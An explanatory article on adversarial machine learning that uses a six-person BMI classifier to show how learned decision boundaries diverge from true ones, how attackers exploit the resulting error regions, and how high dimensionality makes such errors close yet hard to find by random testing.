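# Errors between learned and true decision boundaries in classifiers trained on limited data, and why attackers exploit them

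## How does a classifier trained on six people get its boundary wrong?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, software into harmful or harmless, and photographs of road signs into stop or yield. A training procedure derives the sorting rule from examples whose categories are already known, and the classifier then applies that rule to new inputs. If every possible input is a point on a map, the rule is a boundary line, and the classifier gives one answer on one side and a different answer on the other.

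The correct answers also change along a line, and the classifier's learned line seldom matches it exactly. With few examples, the training procedure has to estimate where the line runs in the gaps between them, and the classifier mislabels inputs that fall between the estimated line and the correct one. These mistakes may be rare enough to ignore in ordinary use, but they matter more when someone gains by causing them. An attacker who can alter an input can try to move it into the region between the two lines, as a spammer does by rewording a message until the filter lets it through. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning.

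For most real tasks, nobody can draw the true boundary, so it is hard to measure how far the learned boundary is from it. The example below is small and artificial, but its true boundary comes from a published definition, so every error can be measured exactly.

### Six people and a straight line

The task is to flag overweight adults from height and weight alone. The World Health Organization (WHO) settles who counts: WHO's *Obesity and overweight* (2025) sets the mark for adults at a body mass index (BMI) of 25 or more, BMI being weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. With height in centimetres, the dividing weight is

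weight = 0.0025 × height²

At 170 cm that comes to 72.25 kg. This curve is the true boundary, the line where the correct label changes. (WHO treats BMI as a stand-in for body fat and notes that a waist measurement can help the diagnosis. Here the label is the BMI category itself, so the correct answer is never in dispute.)

The features are the measurements the classifier uses, here height and weight. The label is the answer for those measurements, either overweight or not overweight. A training set is a collection of inputs with their labels, and this one covers six people.

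| Height (cm) | Weight (kg) | BMI | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 52 | 20.3 | not overweight |
| 170 | 58 | 20.1 | not overweight |
| 180 | 72 | 22.2 | not overweight |
| 160 | 72 | 28.1 | overweight |
| 170 | 88 | 30.4 | overweight |
| 180 | 92 | 28.4 | overweight |

The training procedure receives the heights, weights and labels, but not the BMI column or the formula. Weight alone cannot determine the label, since two of the six people weigh 72 kg and have different labels.

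Someone also has to choose what kind of boundary the classifier can draw, which here is a straight line. Many straight lines separate the three overweight people from the other three. One common method of choosing among them, used by classifiers called support vector machines, is to take the line with the widest margin, which is the distance from the line to the nearest training example.

For these six people, the widest-margin line is weight = height − 98. Two of the people who are not overweight are at (160, 52) and (180, 72). Any line that has both of them on the same side and keeps a certain distance from each also keeps at least that distance from the point halfway between them, (170, 62). The overweight person at (160, 72) is 10 cm and 10 kg away from this halfway point, which on the plot is a distance of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. A separating line has to pass between the two, so its margin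 can be at most half that distance, or 7.1. Only the line that crosses the gap at its midpoint, (165, 67), and at a right angle has this margin. It rises one kilogram per centimetre, which gives weight = height − 98.

The line classifies all six people correctly. At 160 cm it is at 62 kg, between people of 52 and 72 kg. At 170 cm it is at 72 kg, between 58 and 88, and at 180 cm it is at 82 kg, between 72 and 92. The margins were measured with a centimetre and a kilogram as equal lengths on the plot. That choice is arbitrary, and with other data a change of units could change which line has the widest margin. With these six people, the same line has the widest margin when height is in metres or inches.

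A score of six out of six is weak evidence that the line is right, since the procedure chose the line to fit those six people. The usual measure is test accuracy, the share of correct answers on a separate test set. In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) require that the test set share no examples with the training set, because the score should measure how well the classifier performs on new cases.

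### Where the two boundaries part

The learned boundary is the line where the trained classifier's answer changes. Set beside the true boundary, it looks like this:

| Height (cm) | True threshold (kg) | Learned threshold (kg) | Learned minus true (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 42.25 | 32 | −10.25 |
| 150 | 56.25 | 52 | −4.25 |
| 160 | 64 | 62 | −2 |
| 171.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 0 |
| 180 | 81 | 82 | +1 |
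| 190 | 90.25 | 92 | +1.75 |
| 200 | 100 | 102 | +2 |

The gap in the last column is 2 − 0.0025 × (200 − height)². It peaks at 2 kg for a person of 200 cm, reaches zero at 171.7 cm, and falls increasingly fast as height decreases further. Below 171.7 cm the classifier is too strict, so it flags a person of 150 cm and 54 kg, who has a BMI of 24.0. Above 171.7 cm it is too lenient and does not flag a person of 190 cm and 91 kg, who has a BMI of 25.2.

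The error region is the set of inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) formally defines it as the set of inputs x for which f(x) ≠ c(x), where f(x) is the classifier's answer and c(x) is the correct one. In the example, the error region consists of two slivers that meet at a point. Heights of 150 to 200 cm and weights of 40 to 120 kg form a rectangle of 4,000 square units. The sliver of false alarms covers about 42 of those units and the sliver of missed cases about 38, which together make up 2.0% of the area.

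If test subjects were spread evenly over the rectangle, the classifier would have a test accuracy of 98.0%. Real adults are clustered, which affects accuracy in two ways. WHO counts 43% of the world's adults as overweight, so the true boundary runs through a crowded part of the map, and having many people close to it tends to increase errors. But many of those people are also about 170 cm tall, where the learned and true boundaries almost touch, which tends to reduce errors. Which effect is larger depends on the population, so the accuracy for real adults can't be calculated from the area alone.

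The largest error in the table lies outside the rectangle. Everyone in the training set is between 160 and 180 cm tall, so at 130 cm the line is only an extrapolation. It puts the threshold there at 32 kg, so the classifier flags an adult of 130 cm and 38 kg, whose BMI is 22.5. A test set drawn from the general population would barely reveal this error, because it would contain almost nobody of that height. Papernot and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a classifier can reach 100% accuracy and still be wrong about many inputs if those inputs have zero probability of appearing in the test.

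### What pulls the boundaries apart

Security researchers have used a drawing much like this one for a decade. In *Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, McDaniel, Papernot and Celik (2016) drew a plane of possible inputs divided by a smooth curve, the "real decision boundary". Over it they drew a dashed straight line, the "model decision boundary", fitted by a training algorithm to a handful of samples. They labelled the pockets between the two "adversarial regions". They stressed that the training was sound, because the dashed line classifies every training sample correctly and, in their view, nobody could do better without more samples or more information. Training data almost never cover the whole space of inputs, so some error of this kind is to be expected.

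With only six people, the small sample explains most of the error, but the shape of the model's boundary also contributes. In the drawing, the real boundary is curved and the model's boundary, the dashed line, is straight. A thousand more samples would shift and tilt the dashed line, but it would stay straight.

In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) give three reasons why a classifier generally learns only an approximation of the true boundaries: it may learn from few samples, the family of models it comes from may be too limited, and the search for the best settings within that family may be imperfect. They present these as examples, not a complete list, and don't say how much each contributes to the error, although this can be worked out in the six-person example.

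Six examples are too few to determine the boundary. At 170 cm, a straight line that fits all six people can fall anywhere from 62 to 82 kg. One such line, weight = 0.875 × height − 75.8, follows the true curve much more closely than the learned line, weight = height − 98. The widest-margin rule excludes it because it runs nearer to the person at (160, 72), with a margin of 5.9 against 7.1. The data don't favour the worse line. The preference for wide margins came from whoever chose the rule, and it is sensible, but here it produces a less accurate boundary. One well-placed example would help. A seventh person of 150 cm and 54 kg, labelled not overweight, would fall on the wrong side of the learned line and force the procedure to move it.

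Training on more people can't remove all of the error, because a straight boundary has the wrong shape. Over heights of 150 to 200 cm, the line just mentioned keeps the largest miss as small as any straight line can, but it is still 0.78 kg too low at both ends of that range and 0.78 kg too high in the middle, at 175 cm. No straight line can reduce the area of the error region below about 0.5% of the rectangle.

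The example so far involves no imperfect fitting, because six points allow an exact solution. Fitting would be imperfect if the training program tried one line after another and stopped as soon as all six people were on the correct side. It might stop at weight = height − 90, which has a margin of only 1.4. That boundary is 8 kg too high at 171.7 cm, and its error region covers 9.9% of the rectangle. The search could also have stopped at the better line, but only by luck.

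Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, turned the same division into an equation. They compare four prediction rules: the best rule there could be, the best rule within the chosen family, the rule in that family that fits the training set best, and the rule that the training program actually returns. The error of the last, over and above the error of the first, is then a sum:

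excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

Approximation error comes from limiting the classifier to a chosen family, here straight lines. Estimation error comes from fitting a sample instead of the whole population, and optimization error comes from stopping the search early. These errors are defined as averages over all the training sets that could have been drawn. The example has only one, but the same arithmetic works. For people spread evenly over the rectangle, the learned line's 2.0% error splits into 0.5 points of approximation error, 1.5 points of estimation error and no optimization error. For the program that stopped early, the first two are unchanged and optimization error adds 7.9 points.

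So the shortage of training data accounts for about three quarters of the error in this example, and the straightness of the line accounts for the rest. That ratio is specific to this example, but the tradeoff between the terms is general. Bottou and Bousquet point out that a larger family of rules lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error. If the procedure can draw curves as well as straight lines, it can draw the true boundary, but also many wrong curves that fit the six people equally well. Bottou and Bousquet also explain that the optimization error can be ignored when the number of examples is the limit, because there is then enough computing time to make it insignificant. When computing time is the limit, a rough fit to many examples may beat an exact fit to few.

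The names of these errors vary between sources, which can confuse anyone who reads further. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a widely used introduction, uses "approximation uncertainty" for doubt about how close the fitted rule comes to the best rule in the family. Bottou and Bousquet's estimation error measures that same gap. The introduction uses "model uncertainty" for doubt about the family itself.

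### Three meanings of "grey area"

The phrase "grey area", applied to the people the classifier gets wrong, can mean three different things, and more data affects each differently. Even careful writers mix them up. McDaniel and colleagues define their adversarial regions by the distance between two boundaries, but then describe attackers as driving inputs into regions that are "ambiguous with respect to the model". An input can be on the wrong side of the learned boundary without being ambiguous in any ordinary sense. For example, the person of 150 cm and 54 kg has a BMI of 24.0, so anyone who knows the definition can classify them without hesitation.

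That person is in the error region, in one sense of the term. Finding this region requires knowing the true boundary, so outside constructed examples we can usually only estimate the region's size.

Another meaning is the region of disagreement, which is all the inputs on which two classifiers that both fit the training data can give different answers. This definition doesn't require the true boundary. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the idea using the version space, the set of all rules in the chosen family that make no mistakes on the training set. If every rule in the set gives a new input the same label, that label follows from the data and the choice of family. Otherwise, both labels are still possible. More examples can only remove rules from the set, so the region of disagreement shrinks or stays the same. A richer family makes it larger. In one of their drawings, all the straight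 lines that fit the data give a certain point the same label, but the rules split once quadratic curves are also allowed.

The choice of family also matters because agreement among its members guarantees the correct answer only if the family contains the true rule. In the six-person example it does not, because the BMI curve is not a straight line. All the straight lines that fit the six people can therefore agree on how to classify a new person and still be wrong.

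Classifiers for real data often misclassify some of their training examples, so researchers compare models that fit the data about equally well instead of requiring a perfect fit. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (Singh, Keane and Pakrashi, 2026) illustrates the result with ten university admissions models that perform almost identically. Five recommend accepting Mike and five recommend rejecting him. All ten accept Mary, whose record is the same except for a grade average 0.01 higher, so a trivial change to her record would make the models disagree about her too. Singh and colleagues therefore count a prediction as ambiguous if equivalent models disagree about the input itself or about inputs very close to it. This differs from measuring how close an input is to one model's boundary, which doesn't involve comparing models.

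The third meaning is class overlap, where the measured features don't fully determine the correct label, even with unlimited data. The BMI task has no overlap because height and weight determine BMI exactly, but there is a lot when guessing a person's sex from height alone. *SES-of-Origin and BMI in Youth*, a study of twins in Germany and Minnesota, reports average heights for Germans aged 23 to 24 of 166.7 cm for women and 181.1 cm for men, with standard deviations of 6.8 and 7.2 cm. For illustration, these can be rounded to averages of 167 and 181 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm for both. If heights follow a bell curve and the sexes are equally common, the best threshold is halfway between the averages, at 174 cm. This is one standard deviation from each average, so 16% of women are taller than the threshold and 16% of men are shorter. Even the best possible classifier is therefore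 wrong 16% of the time. Measuring a million more people would make the estimate of the threshold more precise but would not reduce that error rate.

That floor is called the Bayes error rate. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) describes it as the lower bound on the error any classifier can achieve on a given problem, and mentions measurement noise and mislabelled examples among the things that can raise it. An imprecise bathroom scale would create some overlap in the BMI task, because two people with true weights on either side of the boundary could get the same reading.

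Whether two classes overlap depends on which features are measured. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. They add that a rule in more dimensions is harder to fit and needs more data, so the extra feature replaces some of the irreducible uncertainty with uncertainty that more data could in principle reduce. Changing the label can also create overlap. If the task were to detect excess body fat instead of a BMI above a threshold, height and weight would no longer settle every case, and the classes would overlap on those two features.

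The two examples show how much the meanings can differ. The BMI classifier has an error region of 2.0%, a much wider region of disagreement, and no overlap. The other classifier guesses sex from height. If it has learned the 174 cm threshold exactly, there is no gap between its boundary and the best one, but it still errs eight times as often as the BMI classifier would on people spread evenly over the rectangle.

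*Data as a Lever* (2025) argues that classifiers can disagree less when the data overlap more. Earlier studies had associated more overlap with more disagreement, which seems plausible because messy data might allow more rival classifiers. The opposite can happen when one compares slightly different versions of a dataset for the same task and fixes the maximum error rate at which a model counts as good. More overlap raises every model's error rate, so some models exceed the limit and drop out of the comparison, and the smaller set that remains can disagree less. The result depends on keeping the limit fixed, but it shows that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring disagreement.

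In practice, it is easy to confuse one kind of error with another, especially when the error comes from a boundary of the wrong shape. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring a classifier's uncertainty, considers the case of fitting only linear models to a strongly curved problem. Typical methods compare several such models and attribute any uncertainty the models share to the data, so they mistake the error caused by the straight lines for class overlap. An engineer who trusted that result would conclude that nothing could be done, even though a more flexible family of models would have fixed the problem. According to the paper, the discrepancy disappears once the models are expressive enough.

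### What an attacker does with the error region

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier labels it wrongly. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places evasion at the deployment stage, after training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the examples or the model during training, which shifts the learned boundary itself.

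Suppose a person who is 190 cm tall and weighs 93 kg wants to avoid being flagged as overweight. Their BMI is 25.8, and the classifier correctly flags them because its learned threshold at that height is 92 kg. They lose 1.5 kg before the weigh-in. At 91.5 kg their BMI is 25.3, which is still overweight by definition, but the classifier no longer flags them because their weight is between the true threshold of 90.25 kg and the learned threshold of 92 kg.

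An attack has to leave the correct label unchanged. Losing 5 kg would also have removed the flag, but it would not have been an attack, because at 88 kg the person has a BMI of 24.4 and should not be flagged. Goodfellow and colleagues impose the same condition on road signs. An attacker who replaces a stop sign with a yield sign has not fooled the classifier, because the sign is now a yield sign.

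Some definitions of an adversarial example don't require the classifier to end up wrong. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes one geometrically, as a point close to the original on the other side of the learned decision boundary. For many purposes the difference doesn't matter, but it does near 171.7 cm, where the learned and true boundaries cross. A person of that height who goes from 73.6 to 73.8 kg crosses both boundaries, and the classifier correctly changes its answer. By the geometric description, this is still an adversarial example. The rest of the discussion uses the stricter definition, which requires the classifier to end up wrong.

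*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the stricter sense in image classifiers. Stalder and colleagues start with an image x that the classifier f labels correctly, and look at every image z within a distance r of it. They pick out the images for which f(z) ≠ h(z) = f(x), where h is the judgement of a human viewer. For these images, the human still gives the original label but the classifier does not. The space they fill is the "adversarial volume", which is the part of the error region within distance r of x where the correct label has not changed. The human judgement supplies the correct label, as the BMI formula does for the six people, but it is a weaker standard because no definition settles what every possible arrangement of pixels depicts. Stalder and colleagues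 therefore have to assume that a single human labelling exists, and their framework leaves out images that could belong to two classes or are inherently hard to classify.

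## Why does a small error matter more under attack?

Test accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, so an error region that few people fall into barely lowers the score. The height-and-weight classifier scores 98.0% on people spread evenly over the rectangle, but that figure doesn't apply to an attacker, who can deliberately choose an input that the classifier gets wrong.

The easiest attack is to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs and hope for a mistake. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this the "test set attack" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. If a classifier's error rate is 2.0%, the attack takes 50 tries on average. Gilmer and colleagues found something similar among users of Not Hotdog, a smartphone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The app is reasonably accurate on everyday pictures, but people with no apparent expertise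 in machine learning fooled it with objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone.

More often, an attacker has a particular input to get through and can alter it only so far. Suppose everyone can shift their weight by up to 3 kg in either direction before the weigh-in, but not their height. Those 3 kg are the attacker's reach, the largest change the attacker is able or allowed to make. At each height, an attack can start inside the error region or anywhere within 3 kg above or below it. This adds 6 kg to the width of the strip at every height, however thin the strip is. Over the 50 cm of heights in the rectangle, it adds 300 square units to the 80 that the error region covers. The total is 380 units out of 4,000, or 9.5%.

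This 9.5% is the error-region risk, the share of inputs from which an attacker with a given reach can get into the error region. Most of the risk comes from the attacker's reach. Halving the error region would cut the ordinary error from 2.0% to 1.0%, but the risk only from 9.5% to 8.5%.

The higher figure matters more when more people attack. If one person in ten attacks, and each succeeds wherever success is possible, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2.0% + 0.1 × 9.5%, or about 2.8%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison of two image classifiers, one with a defence and one without. The defended classifier is somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, so it beats the undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, gives his own view there that, for security, the volume of the error region usually matters less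 than whether its errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models.

### Three ways to count a successful attack

The 9.5% figure also depends on what counts as a successful attack. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts existing definitions by what they compare with the classifier's answer for the altered input. Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f is the classifier's answer and c is the correct label.

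| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Risk in the example, 3 kg reach |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the new answer is wrong for the new input | 9.5% |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x): the new answer differs from the original input's correct label | 7.6% |
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x): the new answer differs from the old answer | 7.5% |

Prediction change is the easiest to calculate because it ignores the true boundary. It covers everyone within 3 kg of the learned boundary, a strip 6 kg wide and 50 cm long, which is 300 units or 7.5%. The corrupted-instance definition covers the same people wherever the two boundaries are less than 3 kg apart. Below about 155 cm, the gap is larger, and some people are misclassified from the start but too far from the learned boundary for a 3 kg change to alter their classification. These people add about 3 units, bringing the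 total to 7.6%.

Robust accuracy, the score that most papers on attacks report, uses the corrupted-instance definition. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a given reach. In the example it is 100% − 7.6%, or 92.4%.

The error-region definition gives a higher figure because it includes people whose correct label changes during the attack. Someone who is 190 cm tall and weighs 88 kg has a BMI of 24.4 and is not overweight. After gaining 2.5 kg they are overweight, with a BMI of 25.1, but at 90.5 kg they are still below the learned threshold of 92 kg. The classifier is now wrong about them, so the error-region definition counts this as a successful attack. The other two definitions don't, because the classifier's answer hasn't changed and still matches the original label. Most people wouldn't call it an evasion either.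 Diochnos and colleagues also mention a stronger definition, under which the new answer must differ from the correct labels of both the old and the new input. This amounts to requiring the attack to leave the correct label unchanged, as in the road-sign example, and it lowers the risk to 5.7%.

All these definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original input and the alteration is too small to change the correct label. Both conditions are plausible for an accurate image classifier and a faint change to the pixels, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* treats the three definitions in the table as nearly equivalent in that setting. The conditions are less plausible for body weight, because a change of 3 kg can easily take someone across the true boundary.

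A perfect classifier shows why the error-region definition suits the picture of two boundaries. If the learned boundary followed the BMI curve exactly, there would be no error region, so the error-region risk would be zero. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions would still give a risk of 7.5%, because anyone within 3 kg of the curve can change category, and the classifier correctly changes its answer when they do.

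The definitions can differ by much more than they do in this example. Diochnos and colleagues tested a simple learning procedure on inputs made of 100 on/off switches, each equally likely to be on or off. The correct label is "yes" only if every switch in a certain set is on. The procedure starts with the rule that all 100 switches must be on, then drops any switch that is off in a training example labelled "yes". If the true set has 20 switches, only about one random input in a million is a "yes", so the 7,232 training examples almost never included one and the procedure kept its starting rule.

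That rule is wrong about one ordinary input in a million. It is also very hard to attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, because about 50 switches are off on average and an attacker must turn on all of them before the classifier answers "yes". But only about 10 of the 20 switches that matter are off. Once an attacker turns these on, the correct answer is "yes" and the classifier still answers "no". The classifier is therefore about five times as fragile when measured by the distance to the nearest mistake as it is under the other two definitions. This happens because the training data contained no examples whose correct answer was "yes".

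### What ten times the data does to the risk

Collecting more data makes the error region smaller. We can check whether the risk falls in proportion by using a version of the weight task with a single feature. Everyone has the same height, so the true boundary is one weight. The training set consists of n people whose weights are drawn uniformly at random from an 80 kg range. The procedure puts its threshold midway between the heaviest person labelled not overweight and the lightest person labelled overweight.

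Let a be the distance from the true threshold up to the next person in the training set, and b the distance down to the next person below. Each averages about 80/n kg. The learned threshold is halfway between these two people, so it misses the true threshold by half the difference between the distances, |a − b|/2. Both distances follow roughly an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones rare, and they vary almost independently. For two such distances, the average difference is the same as the average distance, 80/n. Half of that gives

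average error ≈ 80/(2n) kg

The ordinary error rate is the width of this strip divided by the 80 kg range. With a reach of 3 kg, the risk is the strip's width plus 6 kg, divided by 80 kg.

| People in the training set | Average error (kg) | Ordinary error rate | Error-region risk, 3 kg reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.25% | 7.75% |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.025% | 7.525% |

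Increasing the data from 20 people to 200 removes nine tenths of the ordinary error but less than a quarter of the risk. The risk is four times the error rate with 20 people and 31 times with 200. However much data the procedure receives, the risk stays above 7.5% unless the two thresholds coincide exactly, in which case it drops to zero.

A thin error region helps an attacker only a little, so the situation is less serious than it sounds. Suppose the true threshold is 72.25 kg and the learned one is 72.45 kg. A person who weighs 75 kg must lose slightly more than 2.55 kg to avoid the flag. If they lost slightly more than 2.75 kg, they would no longer be overweight and should pass. The classifier's error therefore saves them 0.2 kg of dieting. With 20 people in the training set, a typical error would save them 2 kg. Error-region risk counts both cases as successes because it measures how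 many inputs can reach an error, not how much the attacker gains.

### Why errors are closer in many dimensions

With one feature, only a small minority of people are within 3 kg of the error. An image classifier may have thousands of features, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a region of small probability can then be close to almost every input. This is because many high-dimensional distributions have a property called concentration of measure, which means that nearly all of the probability lies close to any region that holds a modest share of it.

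*The Role of Input Dimensionality* gives the standard way to measure this. Take a region A that holds at least half of the probability, and expand it to include everything within a distance ε. The concentration function α(ε) is the largest share of the probability that can still be outside, whichever region one started from:

α(ε) = the largest possible value of 1 − μ(A_ε), over all regions A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2

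Here μ is the probability of a region and A_ε is A expanded by ε. In some cases, including points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, α shrinks exponentially as ε grows. An error region usually holds far less than half of the probability, so it needs some expansion to reach one half. A little more expansion then covers nearly all of it.

For Gaussian data, we can calculate exactly how far the median input is from the error region. Suppose that an input has d features, each independently following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the error region is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) containing 1% of inputs. Only the direction at right angles to the boundary affects the distance, and inputs follow the same bell curve along that direction. The top 1% of this curve begins 2.33 standard deviations from the middle, so the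 median input is 2.33 standard deviations from the error region.

This distance is the same for any number of features, but inputs get longer as features are added. An input's squared length is the sum of d squared values that average 1 each, so a typical length is about √d, as *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) also notes.

| Number of features | Typical length of an input | Median distance to the error region, as a share of that length |
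|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 165% |
| 3,072 (a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels) | 55 | 4.2% |
| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels) | 388 | 0.6% |

An attacker has to change the median input beyond recognition when it has two features, but by only 0.6% of its length when it has 150,528. Doubling the distance to 4.65 standard deviations brings 99% of all inputs within range, and is still only 1.2% of the length of the 150,528-feature image.

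One might hope that errors of a different shape would be harder to reach, but the half-space is the defender's best case. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, rely on a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. For an error region with probability μ below one half, and features with standard deviation σ,

median distance to the error region ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

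where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the probability below it. The two sides are equal when the region is a half-space. If the same 1% is broken up into scattered pockets, the median input can only be as close or closer.

The formula also shows that a lower error rate helps little against an attacker. Cutting the rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the median distance the attacker has to go, from 2.33 to 4.75 standard deviations.

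Diochnos and colleagues proved a similar result for strings of n bits, where every string is equally likely and distance is the number of changed bits. It holds for any classifier and any labelling. If the ordinary error is 1% and n is large, changing about 1.17√n bits is enough to raise the error-region risk to 50%, and changing about 2.34√n bits is enough to raise it to 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that means changing about 117 and 234 bits.

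The 1.17 comes from the error region that is hardest to reach, which is a ball around a single string, such as all the strings with very few ones. A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2, or 50. The 1% of strings with the fewest ones have at least 116 fewer than average, so a typical string needs about 116 changes to join them. Any other region of the same probability grows at least as fast when expanded by one bit change at a time.

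The theorem proves that a mistake exists nearby, but not that an attacker could find it with a realistic amount of computing. It also doesn't guarantee that the altered string keeps its original label, because it uses the error-region definition.

### Whether real images behave the same way

Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, nor are they random strings of bits. Diochnos and colleagues state that their results, like the other proofs available in 2018, do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices. If the images of each class occupy a small part of the space and the classes are well separated, a classifier that resists small changes may exist.

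*The Role of Input Dimensionality* tests this on three collections of images: vegetable seeds, dishes of food, and pictures made by ten image generators. It fits the tightest possible box around the images of each class and measures the box's volume at several resolutions. The volume shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. This undermines the proofs, which assume that no class is packed too densely into any part of the space. One well-known guarantee depends on the highest density of any class. With the densities implied by these boxes, it shows only that the chance of a successful attack is greater than some negative number, which is true of any classifier.

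The attacks nevertheless became easier as resolution rose. The authors trained classifiers on the same pictures at 64 × 64 and at 400 × 400 pixels, and measured the smallest average squared change per pixel value that fooled them on 90% of the images they had classified correctly. For the most robust classifier at each resolution, the required change fell about sixfold on the food images and more than twentyfold on the generated ones. In the Gaussian example, where the distance to the error region stays fixed as the number of features grows, the same increase in resolution would reduce it 39-fold. The drop for real classifiers is therefore in the direction the theory predicts, but it is smaller and occurs under conditions where the proofs don't apply. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry, the distribution of the images or the design of the networks. The textbook *From Approximation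 to Emergence* (2026) concludes that concentration of measure probably does not explain practical attacks by itself.

The distribution of images is unknown, so Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to one real image at a time. The noisy copies follow a known distribution, to which the isoperimetric inequality applies exactly. They took several image classifiers, found the noise level at which each got 1% of the copies wrong, and then searched for the error nearest to the clean image. Most of the distances from the clean image to the nearest error were close to what a flat boundary would give.

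In one case, a network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda for a miniature poodle. The typical copy was at a distance of about 31 from the original. If the boundary were flat, that error rate would put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024. Nearby errors are therefore to be expected in a classifier that sometimes fails under heavy noise, although this doesn't explain why it fails under noise.

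### Why random testing misses the errors

A cautious developer might alter some inputs at random and check whether the answers change. In the weight example, a few tries would expose the problem, because shifting the weight of a 190 cm, 93 kg person at random by up to 3 kg either way puts them in the error region 29% of the time.

For an input with many features, d, only about 1/√d of a random change's length points towards the boundary, so the change has to be about √d times as long as the shortest one that crosses it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for flat and slightly curved boundaries, and found that it closely matched the behaviour of deep networks. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) gives the same √d factor for two specific kinds of noise. For an image with 150,528 values, √d is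 about 388.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, calculated how often random testing succeeds. Suppose that a flat boundary is at distance ε from an input with n features, and that a tester picks points at random from a ball of radius δ around the input. The chance that a point is across the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

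If the ball's radius is twice the distance to the boundary, this gives 37.5% for two features, about 3% for 20 and less than one in three million for 100. For 3,072 features, the chance is below one in 10¹⁹¹. The number of random tests needed to find an error grows exponentially with the number of features.

Their experiments compared this with real networks. For each image, they first ran a directed attack, which uses the network's calculations to choose the direction of the change. Where the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random changes, with lengths up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the attack. The table gives the share of images on which at least one random change caused a mistake.

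| Test images | Features | Directed attack succeeded | Random, up to 2× | Random, up to 5× | Random, up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, ResNet50 network) | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

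The random columns cover only the images on which the directed attack had succeeded, so each had a known error nearby. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 random changes of up to twice the length needed to reach the error missed it on more than 99.8% of the images. On ImageNet, even random changes of ten times the needed length missed it on 97.5%.

At ten times the length, random changes succeeded much more often on GTSRB and CIFAR-10 than the formula predicts. For 3,072 features, it gives a chance of about one in ten million per try, so even 2,000 tries would be very unlikely to succeed. Either the boundaries near these images are not flat, or the directed attacks had not found the shortest path across them. The formula is useful for estimating the trend, but it predicts the success rate for a particular network poorly.

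Sutton and colleagues trace the effect to the margin between the boundary and the data. They constructed a contrasting case in which typical inputs get closer to the boundary as the number of features grows, and random changes expose the weakness at a rate that doesn't fade. So in a problem with thousands of features, the widest-margin rule that chose the line for the six people would also help to hide the classifier's weaknesses from random tests.

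Ordinary test sets can also miss rare errors. Gilmer and colleagues cite a classifier for an artificial high-dimensional dataset whose test error was below one in 100 million. A test on a million ordinary inputs would most likely have found no mistakes, but an attacker searching for them could find them reliably.

Random noise can be useful for testing a classifier if it is strong enough. Noise as small as an attacker's changes will reveal almost no errors. With 3,072 features and a flat boundary, noise 24 times as long as the shortest successful attack causes a mistake on 1% of tries. Ford and colleagues used error rates under such noise to predict how close the nearest errors are.

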